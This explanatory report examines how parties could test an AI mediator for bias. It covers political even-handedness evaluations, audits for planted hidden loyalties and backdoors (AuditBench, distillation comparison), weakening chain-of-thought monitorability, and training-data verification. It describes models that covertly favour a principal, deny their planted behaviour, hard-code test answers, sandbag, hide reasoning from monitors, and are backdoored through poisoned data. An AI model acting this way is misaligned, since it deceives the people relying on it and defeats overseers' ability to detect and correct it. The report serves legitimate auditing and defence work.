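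Running the test disputes reveals them to whoever operates the model, so each set stays secret only until its first use. A party needs a new set after every model update.

### How developers measure political even-handedness

Developers have the most experience with a related question, whether a model treats the political left and right alike. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses pairs of opposing requests, such as ones about Democratic and Republican health policies. An AI grader compares the two replies for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would earn a low score. The evaluation also records how often a model refuses and how often it acknowledges opposing views. On 1,350 pairs across 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude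 Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Later Claude models scored about the same or higher. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates it slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October 2026 Anthropic reported 99% for three 5.5 models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site. The site could not find how many pairs were tested or what grader was used. In the site's own test, which was designed differently, two of the models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs. Because the sample was so small, the true rates could be anywhere from 82% to 100%.

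OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes 100 topics and asks about each in five ways, from a charged liberal question to a charged conservative one. A version of GPT-5 grades the replies on five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully
- refusing without good reason

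On a scale where 0 is unbiased, the older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral questions produced little bias. Strongly charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones did, so anyone testing a mediator should also mirror the parties' tone and check whether its proposals shift more in response to one side's anger than the other's.

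OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies show signs of political bias. That figure depends on how many replies concern politics. If one in a thousand did, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that 10% of political replies showed signs of bias. A party to a dispute needs the rate for disputes like its own. A year later, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) referred to this evaluation but gave no new scores.

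Both vendors chose the questions and the definition in these evaluations and used their own models as graders. Anthropic's grader and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed on only 85%. This shows that the grading is consistent, but two models trained on similar text could share a slant or blind spots. The two graders did differ in one respect. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. A mediator could likewise reply courteously to a party without ever addressing its main demand.

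Anthropic published its questions and grading instructions, so a sceptic can rerun the test without trusting the reported scores. But the test covers only single replies, mostly about American politics. Anthropic also ran its own models with the instructions used on Claude.ai, and found that such instructions can noticeably affect even-handedness. A mediation service would write different ones. Above all, a high score on a vendor's own test cannot rule out deliberate favouritism by that vendor.

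### How much the test conditions matter

Independent tests can mislead too. In June 2026 Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, tested leading chatbots for the Washington Post. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, repeated the test on two models. The Post had told the models to answer in at most 30 words at a ninth-grade reading level. The essay's author removed these conditions step by step, then dropped fringe questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. The table gives the share of replies that contained only left-leaning arguments:

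| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| None of the Post's instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

None of the removed instructions mentioned politics. A mediator told to keep its summaries short might likewise drop one side's case, so the test has to use the same length limits as the real sessions.

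A mediator can also present both sides and still favour one. According to the same essay, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's replies leaned at least slightly left when AI judges looked for any preference at all, but only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. Each party could therefore design a test that looked respectable but gave the result it wanted, so the written specification should fix the test conditions and the scoring too.

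A mediator needs testing even when its vendor has declared its sympathies. Gab, a right-wing social network, says it built its model Arya on conservative principles. But in the Post's test, Arya gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

### How users of both parties rate the models

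Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked members of the public to judge the anonymised answers in head-to-head comparisons. They collected 180,126 assessments from 10,007 Americans, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025). Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that users perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a left-leaning slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven companies.

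The Democrats' ratings are the more persuasive evidence. If partisans tend to think neutral sources are against them, Democrats rating a neutral source would have seen a slant to the right. In a test of a mediator, if A's raters admitted that the proposals favour A, that would deserve more weight than any number of complaints from B's raters.

According to Harrison, Hall concedes that a correct answer may not seem neutral and that one that seems neutral may be wrong. The researchers also found that instructing a model to take a neutral stance made its answers seem less biased and more trustworthy. This is an easy remedy for an accidental slant, but an operator could remove the instruction just as easily.

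A third approach compares models with actual political parties. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes an analysis of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. The researchers classified each text as for, against or neutral, and compared the results with the positions of the parties in parliament. No party came out ahead. Three developers' models appear in all three kinds of study, and they compare as follows:

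| Developer | Ratings by Americans, 2025 | Anthropic's paired requests, 2025 | Comparison with Swedish parties, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Strongest left-leaning slant | 89% | Mostly neutral, balanced texts |
| xAI | Second-strongest left-leaning slant | 96% | Outlier on migration, crime and gender |
| Google | Least slanted | 97% | No marked deviation |

The studies may disagree partly because they tested different versions of the models, but they also measured different things. Grok can help both sides equally well when asked to argue a case, yet seem slanted when asked for its own answer. A mediator does both kinds of work, since it restates each party's case and then makes its own proposal.

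### How many disputes a test needs

Suppose a tester runs independent disputes with equal merits and counts how often the proposal favours A. An impartial mediator would favour A 50% of the time, and the tester wants to detect a true rate of 52%. At 95% confidence, an impartial mediator has a 5% chance of failing by bad luck. At 80% power, a mediator with the 52% tilt has an 80% chance of failing, as it should. The required number of disputes is

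n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.52 × 0.48))² / (0.52 − 0.5)² ≈ 4,900

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values on the normal curve that correspond to the chosen confidence and power. With 4,900 disputes, the tester would raise the alarm if A's share fell outside the range from 48.6% to 51.4%. Halving the tilt roughly quadruples the number:

| True share of proposals favouring A | Independent disputes needed |
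|---|---|
| 60% | about 190 |
| 55% | about 780 |
| 52% | about 4,900 |
| 51% | about 19,600 |

Running 100 disputes 49 times each also yields 4,900 results, but they are not independent, because the details of a dispute affect all its runs. If the correlation between runs of the same dispute is 0.2, the results are equivalent to only 4,900 / (1 + 48 × 0.2), or about 460, independent trials. That is enough to detect a rate of about 56.5%, but not 52%.

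Testers need far fewer disputes if they run each one twice, swapping the parties' identities the second time, and measure how far the proposal moves. Suppose proposals have a standard deviation of 20 points between disputes and 5 points between repeated runs of the same dispute. To detect an average difference of 2 points between two separate sets of disputes, testers would need about 1,700 disputes in each set. Pairing the runs removes the variation between disputes, so about 100 pairs are enough, provided that the swap has a similar effect in each.

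Testing many characteristics makes false alarms more likely. If a party checks 20 of them at 95% confidence, an impartial mediator has a 64% chance of failing at least one check. A threshold of 0.25% for each check brings the overall risk back to about 5%, but detecting a 52% tilt then takes about 9,300 disputes per characteristic.

Random trials can also miss a large tilt if it rarely appears. If it affects one dispute in a thousand, the chance that 1,000 trials all miss it is 0.999^1000, or 0.37. With 3,000 trials, the chance falls to 0.05. Even when a trial catches the tilt, a single lopsided proposal can look much like random variation, so the tester has to rerun every suspicious dispute to see whether the result recurs.

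### Why a mediator can pass and still be biased

A large sample does not help if the test disputes are unlike the real one. Testing a mediator on a two-page dispute over a deposit reveals little about how it will handle months of talks and thousands of pages of river data. Old disputes of the same kind, used with the original documents and the parties' permission, make better tests than invented ones.

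The opposite mistake is to blame the mediator for real differences in merit. If landlords have the better evidence in 60 of 100 disputes, an impartial mediator may well favour them 60 times. Tests for political bias have the same problem. The LessWrong essay argues that some answers, such as that tariffs tend to be harmful, count as left-leaning only because they report the evidence. Supporters of tariffs would dispute that reading of the evidence, and anyone testing a mediator will face similar arguments about which facts are settled. Mirrored disputes avoid most of these arguments because the tester decides what the evidence is.

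A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Invented disputes tend to be short and tidy, and a swap test submits nearly the same text twice, so either could reveal the test. According to its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic has reviewed training data for "verbalized grader awareness", passages in which a model writes that it is being graded. Reading a model's written reasoning could expose such awareness, but the same document rates Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what that reasoning contains.

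Testers can make it harder for the mediator to recognise test runs by spreading them over several accounts and weeks and mixing them with ordinary cases. They can also ask a different model to sort test disputes from real ones. If it is right 90% of the time, the mediator could probably tell them apart too.

Favouritism is hardest to find when it depends on something no tester thought to vary. Suppose it appears only when ten yes-or-no details of a dispute all have particular values. If each value is equally likely, it affects one random dispute in 1,024, and 3,000 trials would probably catch it at least once. But if it depends on a phrase that none of the test disputes contains, no number of trials will reveal it, and anyone who planted it would choose such a phrase.

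## Inspecting the model for a hidden allegiance

An accidental bias will usually show in many disputes, but someone can deliberately train a mediator to favour one government only when that government has something at stake, and to deny any preference when asked. Such a tendency is a hidden allegiance, which researchers call a secret loyalty.

Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, use "principal" for the actor whose interests the model advances. The principal could be a hostile state, an executive at an AI company or some other powerful actor. According to Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a loyalty may become active only on a narrow trigger or leave the model to assess every situation for itself, and the resulting action may be fixed in advance or left to the model's judgement. *how much should we worry about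 secretly loyal ais*, an essay on LessWrong, names company leaders and state actors as the greatest concern, partly because senior staff can reach the training systems and bypass security. For a mediator, these actors are the vendor and the host government.

Kwon and colleagues also cite a deployed model, xAI's Grok 4, that consulted the views of the company's owner, Elon Musk, before answering some politically sensitive questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". In another user's run, it searched for Grok's own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked whom "one" should support, it produced a long comparison of both sides' arguments.

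Grok's instructions did not mention Musk. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and looked for what Musk or the company had said. The behaviour therefore doesn't appear to be deliberate sabotage, but a mediator that did the same would still favour its owner's friends. xAI responded by adding an instruction to answer independently, but another operator running the same model could leave it out.

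A model can also favour whoever supervises it. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials in which eight leading models made investment recommendations for a fictional company. The results suggest the models favoured the chief executive they reported to, even at the company's expense. An AI mediator whose instructions name one party's ministry as its supervisor might therefore favour that ministry even if nobody had tampered with it.

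### Listing the suspects

Security researchers have long studied backdoors, which are trained reactions to a trigger such as a particular phrase. Nearly anything could be the trigger, so defenders cannot list all the possibilities. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, an online essay, points out that defenders can list the actors who might plausibly plant a loyalty and test for each one. In the Nile dispute, the list might include Egypt, Ethiopia, their main allies, the vendor and the host government.

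Checking each item on the list takes a lot of work, because testers have to examine many situations and separate steady favouritism from chance. The list is also less useful if the loyalty stays dormant until someone enters a password. Kwon and colleagues report that openly available models can already be given secret loyalties that auditors miss if they only question the model. A party therefore needs to know how often its auditors would find an allegiance that exists.

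### What automated auditors found

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured this using 56 versions they built of Meta's model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another was giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally. The models rarely admitted their behaviour when asked.

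The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its instructions told it to find a planted behaviour but not what the behaviour was. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools. These were some of the results:

| What the auditor could do | Successful audits |
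|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have it continue many varied pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have it write the user's messages in many varied conversations | 53.2% |
| Chat, and supply the first words of its answers to many varied questions | 51.6% |
| Chat, and read transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Chat, and adjust its internal activity toward honesty | 22.3% |

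All except the last are black-box methods. But an ordinary chat window offers none of the three most successful tools, so an audit agreement would have to provide for them. These tools also worked only when a second model generated the varied inputs. When the auditor had to come up with its own inputs, the success rate stayed at around 35%, and the auditor never used text continuation in two thirds of the audits that offered it.

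The tool that generated users' messages was especially useful for finding the favouritism toward Anthropic. With it, the auditor succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. The auditor rarely found the favouritism through chat, and looking inside the model did not help. The generated users repeatedly mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor compared how the model treated staff from different companies. Auditors of a mediator could similarly check whether the submissions it generates keep coming from one government.

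The auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained each model not to confess, using a weaker or a stronger method. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time with document-trained models that received the weaker training, but only 22.2% of the time with conversation-trained models that received the stronger training. With the latter group, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind a sabotaged mediator would resemble, but a competent saboteur would presumably choose the kind that is harder to audit.

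Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the results do not show how often the auditor would falsely accuse a model without one. False accusations are a real danger because, when the researchers adjusted models' internal activity toward honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them. A mediator's confession would therefore need independent confirmation.

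Human teams had attempted similar audits before. Sheshadri and colleagues recount that in 2025 Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three teams found it. This is encouraging, but with only four teams the true success rate could be anywhere from 19% to 99%. Later that year the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an exercise that tested ten ways of detecting models that deliberately underperform. Questioning alone was not enough to identify them. People cannot repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, which is one reason researchers turned to automated auditors.

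### What access to the weights adds

A white-box audit can examine the model's weights and its internal activity, which is the numbers it calculates while producing each word. One tool breaks this activity into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". Another is a model trained to describe the activity in plain language.

AuditBench gives mixed evidence on how much these tools help. In one version of a model trained to be sceptical of laws regulating AI, chat alone revealed the scepticism in 1 of 16 audits, the feature tool in 8 and the descriptive tool in 14, but two of the black-box tools revealed it in 15. Across the document-trained models with the weaker training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

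Part of the problem was that the auditor could not use what it saw. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to known tests. The feature tool pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A skilled human team might have followed the clue, so these figures probably understate what white-box access offers.

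Access to the weights also lets auditors compare a suspect model with the one it came from. Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026), in *Distill to Detect*, tried this on small models with a hidden preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta. On unrelated subjects, the models' text looked normal, but the probabilities behind each word still differed slightly from the original model's. The method works as follows:

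1. The auditors take 5,000 everyday requests that have nothing to do with the suspected preference.
2. They attach a small set of adjustable numbers to the original model and leave its weights alone.
3. They train those numbers to make the original's word probabilities match the suspect's. (Formally, they minimise the average of Σ *p* log(*p*/*q*), where *p* is the suspect's probability for a word and *q* is the adjusted original's.)
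4. They question the adjusted original.

The added numbers are too few to copy every difference between the models, so they mostly capture whatever is consistent across requests. A hidden preference is consistent, while the other effects of training are scattered and help to mask it. The adjusted model therefore shows the preference more openly than the suspect did. Two automated auditors examined the models before and after, in 30 sessions each:

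| Hidden preference | Auditor | Found in the suspect model | Found after the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owls | Petri | 37% | 70% |
| Owls | AuditBench's auditor | 13% | 30% |
| Fanta | Petri | 33% | 100% |
| Fanta | AuditBench's auditor | 17% | 67% |

The comparison works only if the auditors have an original model they trust. If a vendor had built the allegiance in from the start, both models would contain it and comparing them would not reveal it. A preference for Fanta is also much simpler than a tendency to help a government, and the models tested were far smaller than those a mediation service would use.

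Talaei and colleagues emphasise that defenders usually don't know what a hidden preference is about. Each party to a dispute, however, has a good idea whom the mediator might favour. Auditors could give the model a clause that benefits Egypt and an equivalent one that benefits Ethiopia, and compare its internal activity on the two. They could also examine proposals it nearly made. In the sale with limits of $80 and $100, a mediator might propose an even $90 while giving $98 a probability of 20% and $82 only 2%. Auditors with access to the probabilities could see that tilt in a single run. Internal activity is harder to interpret, because any mediator needs to process a lot of information about Egypt, and auditors may struggle to tell knowledge of a country from allegiance to it.

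### An audit that adversaries could accept

These experiments suggest how opposed parties could audit a mediator, though this is a proposal and not an established practice:

1. Each side appoints its own team of auditors.
2. Both teams get equal access to the weights, the original model if there is one, the operator's instructions and computing time. If the vendor discloses its training data, both can search it for planted examples.
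3. Both teams first examine decoys, which are copies of the mediator. Some have a known implant and some are clean, and the teams do not know which are which.
4. The teams then examine the real mediator. A team that reports an allegiance has to supply a test that the other team can repeat.

Equal access matters because auditors' findings can depend on the materials they receive. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) found this when it gave automated auditors different materials for examining coding agents. If only one team had the operator's instructions, the two teams might disagree for that reason alone, and each side would suspect the other of bad faith.

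The decoys measure two error rates, and the side that needs to trust a rate should supply the decoys for it. Ethiopia wants to know how often its team would miss an allegiance to Egypt, so Ethiopian experts who have no contact with the team should prepare the implanted decoys. Egypt wants to know how often Ethiopia's team reports an allegiance in a clean model, so Egypt should supply the clean decoys. Egypt could cheat by hiding an implant in a "clean" decoy, so that a correct detection would be counted as a false alarm. Observers from both sides should therefore watch the clean decoys being prepared. The vendor should not learn which implants the teams missed, since it would then know which kinds could escape detection.

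An accidental flaw can also reveal which models are decoys. While checking their models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that many ended their answers with an invented user reply. They traced this to an error in the data for the stronger training against confessing, corrected it and retrained the models. An audit team might learn to recognise a quirk like this instead of the implant, and its score would then not measure its ability to find a real allegiance. To reduce this risk, the clean copies should go through the same amount of additional training as the implanted ones, but on harmless material. Teams can practise on the public AuditBench models, although the behaviours hidden in them are also public.

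### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose Ethiopia thinks there is a 20% chance that the mediator has a hidden allegiance to Egypt. Its team examines 20 decoys with implanted allegiances and detects 14, a detection rate of 70%. It also wrongly flags 2 of 20 clean decoys, a false alarm rate of 10%. The team then examines the real mediator and finds no hidden allegiance.

Imagine 1,000 mediators that all look like this one to Ethiopia. By its estimate, 200 have the allegiance, and the team would miss 60 of them. The other 800 are clean, and the team would pass 720. So 60 of the 780 mediators that pass have the allegiance, and Ethiopia's estimate should fall from 20% to about 8%. In general,

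Remaining suspicion = *s*(1 − *d*) / [*s*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*)]

where *s* is the initial suspicion, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The detection rate makes a large difference:

| Detection rate | Suspicion after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 22%, the average for AuditBench's hardest models | 18% |
| 46% | 13% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 88% | 3% |

With only 20 implanted decoys, the team's true detection rate could be from 46% to 88%, so Ethiopia can conclude only that its suspicion should fall to between 3% and 13%. If Ethiopia's suspicion had started at 60%, a detection rate of 70% would lower it to 33%, which may still be too high for Ethiopia to accept the mediator.

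An accusation is not conclusive either. The team would correctly accuse 140 of the 1,000 mediators and wrongly accuse 80, so about 64% of its accusations would be right. The accusing team should therefore have to provide a test that its opponents can repeat.

Ethiopia cannot keep reducing its suspicion by repeating the same audit, because an auditor that misses an allegiance once will probably miss it again. A second audit is more useful if it uses different tools. In AuditBench, auditors using only chat detected a model's concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 audits, but almost never detected the scepticism about regulation in the version described above.

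The measured detection rate is also likely to be too high. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that implants added by brief extra training may be easier to find than tendencies that developed more gradually. A real saboteur might also have had years to prepare and access to the same auditing tools. Ethiopia could allow for this by assuming a lower detection rate than its team achieved.

### The mediator's written reasoning as evidence

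Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and auditors can read it for signs of favouritism. This is how users discovered that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's opinions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in this kind of monitoring, but warns that it misses some misbehaviour and might not remain possible.

The warning now looks justified. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for AISI that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*). One such property is a model's need to write down its steps. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about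 40 minutes. The limit for models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. Working out how to shade a price by a few dollars is easier than solving such problems, so a mediator could do it without leaving a written trace.

AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models do this in ordinary use. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) likewise concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as developers scale them up.

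Written reasoning is therefore much better at raising a disputing party's suspicions than at removing them. A passage in which the mediator looks for a way to help Egypt would be good grounds for rejecting the mediator. A balanced passage is weak evidence of impartiality and might even do harm. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) describes the usual practice as having one model review both the actions and the reasoning of another. In mediation, that would mean checking whether the terms follow from the reasons given and also judging the terms on their own.

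In caucus mediation, the model's reasoning contains both parties' secrets. In the sale, it would include both price limits, so neither party could read it during the talks. Each side could instead supply a program that reads the reasoning on a sealed machine and reports only whether it found a suspicious passage. A party could still learn something about the other side's limit by designing its program to raise the alarm whenever that limit was above a certain figure, so both sides would need to inspect the programs beforehand.

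## What disclosure of training data can and cannot show

An audit of the finished model always leaves some suspicion, so a party may also ask what data the vendor used to train the mediator. Disclosure could support three claims: that the data contain certain material, that the vendor trained this model on those data and nothing else, and that training on them produces an impartial mediator. Each claim needs its own evidence. A vendor could show both parties a balanced dataset but train the mediator on a different one, or train it on the balanced dataset and still produce a mediator that favours one party.

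### What the data contain

Suppose Ethiopia wants to know how much of a model's training text about the Nile came from each country's press. The least it can expect is the public summary that the EU's AI Act has required vendors of new general-purpose models to publish since August 2025. Vendors of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a vendor to describe the languages in its data, name the large public datasets it used, and list the top 10% of the websites it collected from, by amount of content.

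The template does not require vendors to disclose the exact mix of sources. Vendors report the total amount of text as one of three ranges, and the middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, a factor of 10,000. Ethiopia might therefore learn that the data include Amharic, but not whether Amharic makes up 1% of the text or 0.001%. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the Commission for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures on size and composition. A small newspaper's site may also go unlisted because it falls outside the top 10% of websites. The Commission recommends that vendors tell copyright holders on request whether they used an unlisted site, but this is voluntary.

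Licensed text is a more serious gap. If a vendor had licensed the archive of Egypt's state press, it would only have to disclose in its summary that it had licensed some text. The summary also doesn't have to cover documents the mediator receives while in use, and vendors can wait up to six months to update it after further training unless the change is significant.

Vendors disclose less than the template requires. When enforcement began in August 2026, no vendor had named the websites it collected from, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which version. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for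 information*. The Office can fine a vendor up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it does not check whether a vendor used specific content.

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a running tally, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. It grades them for transparency and for usefulness:

| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
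|---|---|---|
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | A | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 (DeepSeek) | D+ | D+ |

These grades measure how well a vendor filled in the form. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method, which scores up to 242 points, such as whether an answer is clear and complete. The paper gives one model, Bria 3.2, high marks partly because it used only licensed data, and the template requires little information about such data. A good grade is therefore not evidence that the data are balanced.

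California's AB 2013 has applied since January 2026 and requires a "high-level summary" of training datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include where the data came from, when the vendor collected them, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, as Tech Newsday's *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law* (2026) reports. OpenAI and Anthropic responded with broad descriptions and few specifics (PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026)). xAI sued to block the law. A judge refused a preliminary injunction in March, and xAI appealed. The appeal was still pending in July, when the Knight Institute filed a brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) supporting greater transparency. In *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, CAIDP expected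 a ruling before the end of the year.

Fully open projects go much further. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Apertus release their code and either their training data or the means to rebuild it. Ethiopian analysts could search this data for every document about the dam. They might, for example, find 200,000 documents, with 45% from Egyptian publishers and 6% from Ethiopian ones. They could also count how often the documents call Egypt's share of the water a historic right. They should count by publisher as well as by language, because an article in Arabic may be Sudanese, and Egypt and Ethiopia both have newspapers in English. They would also need to know how often each source was repeated during training, since a document used three times has more influence than one used once.

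A vendor that won't publish its data could let both parties inspect it in private. Analysts from each side would run searches on a sealed machine and take away only the counts. The inspection could cover licensed archives, the examples used in fine-tuning, and the guide that people or models used to score the answers. The fine-tuning material may matter more than the news archives, because it directly shapes how the model treats the people it talks to. Vendors have commercial reasons to refuse. According to CAIDP, xAI argues in the California case that even basic information about its data is a trade secret.

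| Form of disclosure | What Ethiopia could learn | What it could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| EU summary | Languages, large public datasets and, if the vendor complies, the main websites | The share from each side, or whose text the vendor licensed |
| California summary | General types of source and dates of collection | In practice, nearly anything about particular sources |
| Full release | The exact share from each publisher, and the wording of every article | Whether the vendor used other data as well |
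| Private inspection | The same, plus licensed text and fine-tuning examples | Whether the vendor used other data as well |

Nobody can read a whole collection, but a random sample is enough to measure ordinary imbalance. With 10,000 randomly chosen documents about the Nile, analysts could estimate Egypt's share to within about one percentage point. But sampling is almost useless against sabotage. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites research in which about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger. If someone hid 250 documents among a billion, a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 1 in 400 chance of including any of them.

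### Whether the model came from those data

To check that a vendor really used the data it disclosed, an inspector can repeat parts of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, defined this problem and proposed a set of tests, building on earlier methods for proving that a developer had trained a model itself. The vendor saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals during training. It gives the inspector these checkpoints, the data in the order it used them, the code and the settings. The inspector then works as follows:

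1. Choose a segment of the training run between two checkpoints.
2. Load the earlier checkpoint and train it on the data that the vendor listed for that segment.
3. Compare the resulting weights with the later checkpoint.

Small variations in hardware mean that even two honest runs end with slightly different weights. The inspector therefore measures the difference relative to how far the weights moved:

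Error = distance between the re-run's weights and the reported ones / average distance of the two from the starting checkpoint

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 2%. The inspector can repeat the segment several times to measure how much the repeats differ from one another, and reject a record whose error is clearly larger.

Re-running everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the inspector checks only a sample. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments of equal length and the inspector repeats 50 of them, using 5% of the original computation. If the vendor secretly added data in 100 segments, the sample has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. If the vendor added data in only one segment, the chance is 5%.

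Tests that take less computation than a re-run can show which segments are worth re-running. For a short time after training on a text, a model predicts that text better than similar text it has not trained on. An inspector can use 1% of the data to check whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the text the vendor says came just before it. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and found that it exposed invented checkpoints and flagged segments in which the vendor had skipped some of the data it listed. This would help Ethiopia if a vendor claimed to have included Ethiopian newspapers but had left them out.

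These tests take about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, excluding re-runs. The GPT-2 experiment had 18 segments, so repeating just one would have added another 5.6%. Saving checkpoints more often reduces the computation each re-run needs.

A record can pass all these checks and still be false, because different records can lead to the same weights. The crudest forgery is to claim that training started from the finished weights. A more careful vendor could choose starting weights or data that lead to the model it already has. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues derive both the starting weights and the order of the data from a cryptographic hash of the whole dataset. Any change to the data would then completely change both, so a forger could not choose the data and the starting weights separately. They consider successful forgery very difficult but have not proved it impossible.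 The vendor also has to follow this procedure from the start of training, so the procedure cannot protect models already trained without it.

The hardest part of the claim to verify is "and nothing else". The method can catch a vendor that swapped one library for another, but it can miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, or small direct changes to the weights. Choi and colleagues state that it cannot yet find planted triggers. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, which vendors widely use to shape a model's conduct. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers and then trains on their scores, so those data do not exist when training begins. The method would therefore be least helpful to a party that fears deliberate favouritism.

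The inspector also needs suitable hardware and access to the vendor's most valuable secrets. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss re-running sampled work in a data centre that all sides trust not to leak, but they consider such a facility difficult to achieve. They also expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective. An employee who knows of an undeclared dataset could report it even if it was too small for any re-run to detect.

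### Whether suitable data make an impartial mediator

Even a complete and truthful record of the training data doesn't show how the model will behave. Access to the data is most clearly useful because auditors may find planted examples that they would miss by questioning the finished model. Lamerton and Roger tested this by training versions of Alibaba's model Qwen 2.5 to favour one politician. In narrow circumstances, the models encouraged users to take extreme and harmful action that would benefit that politician. Otherwise they behaved normally.

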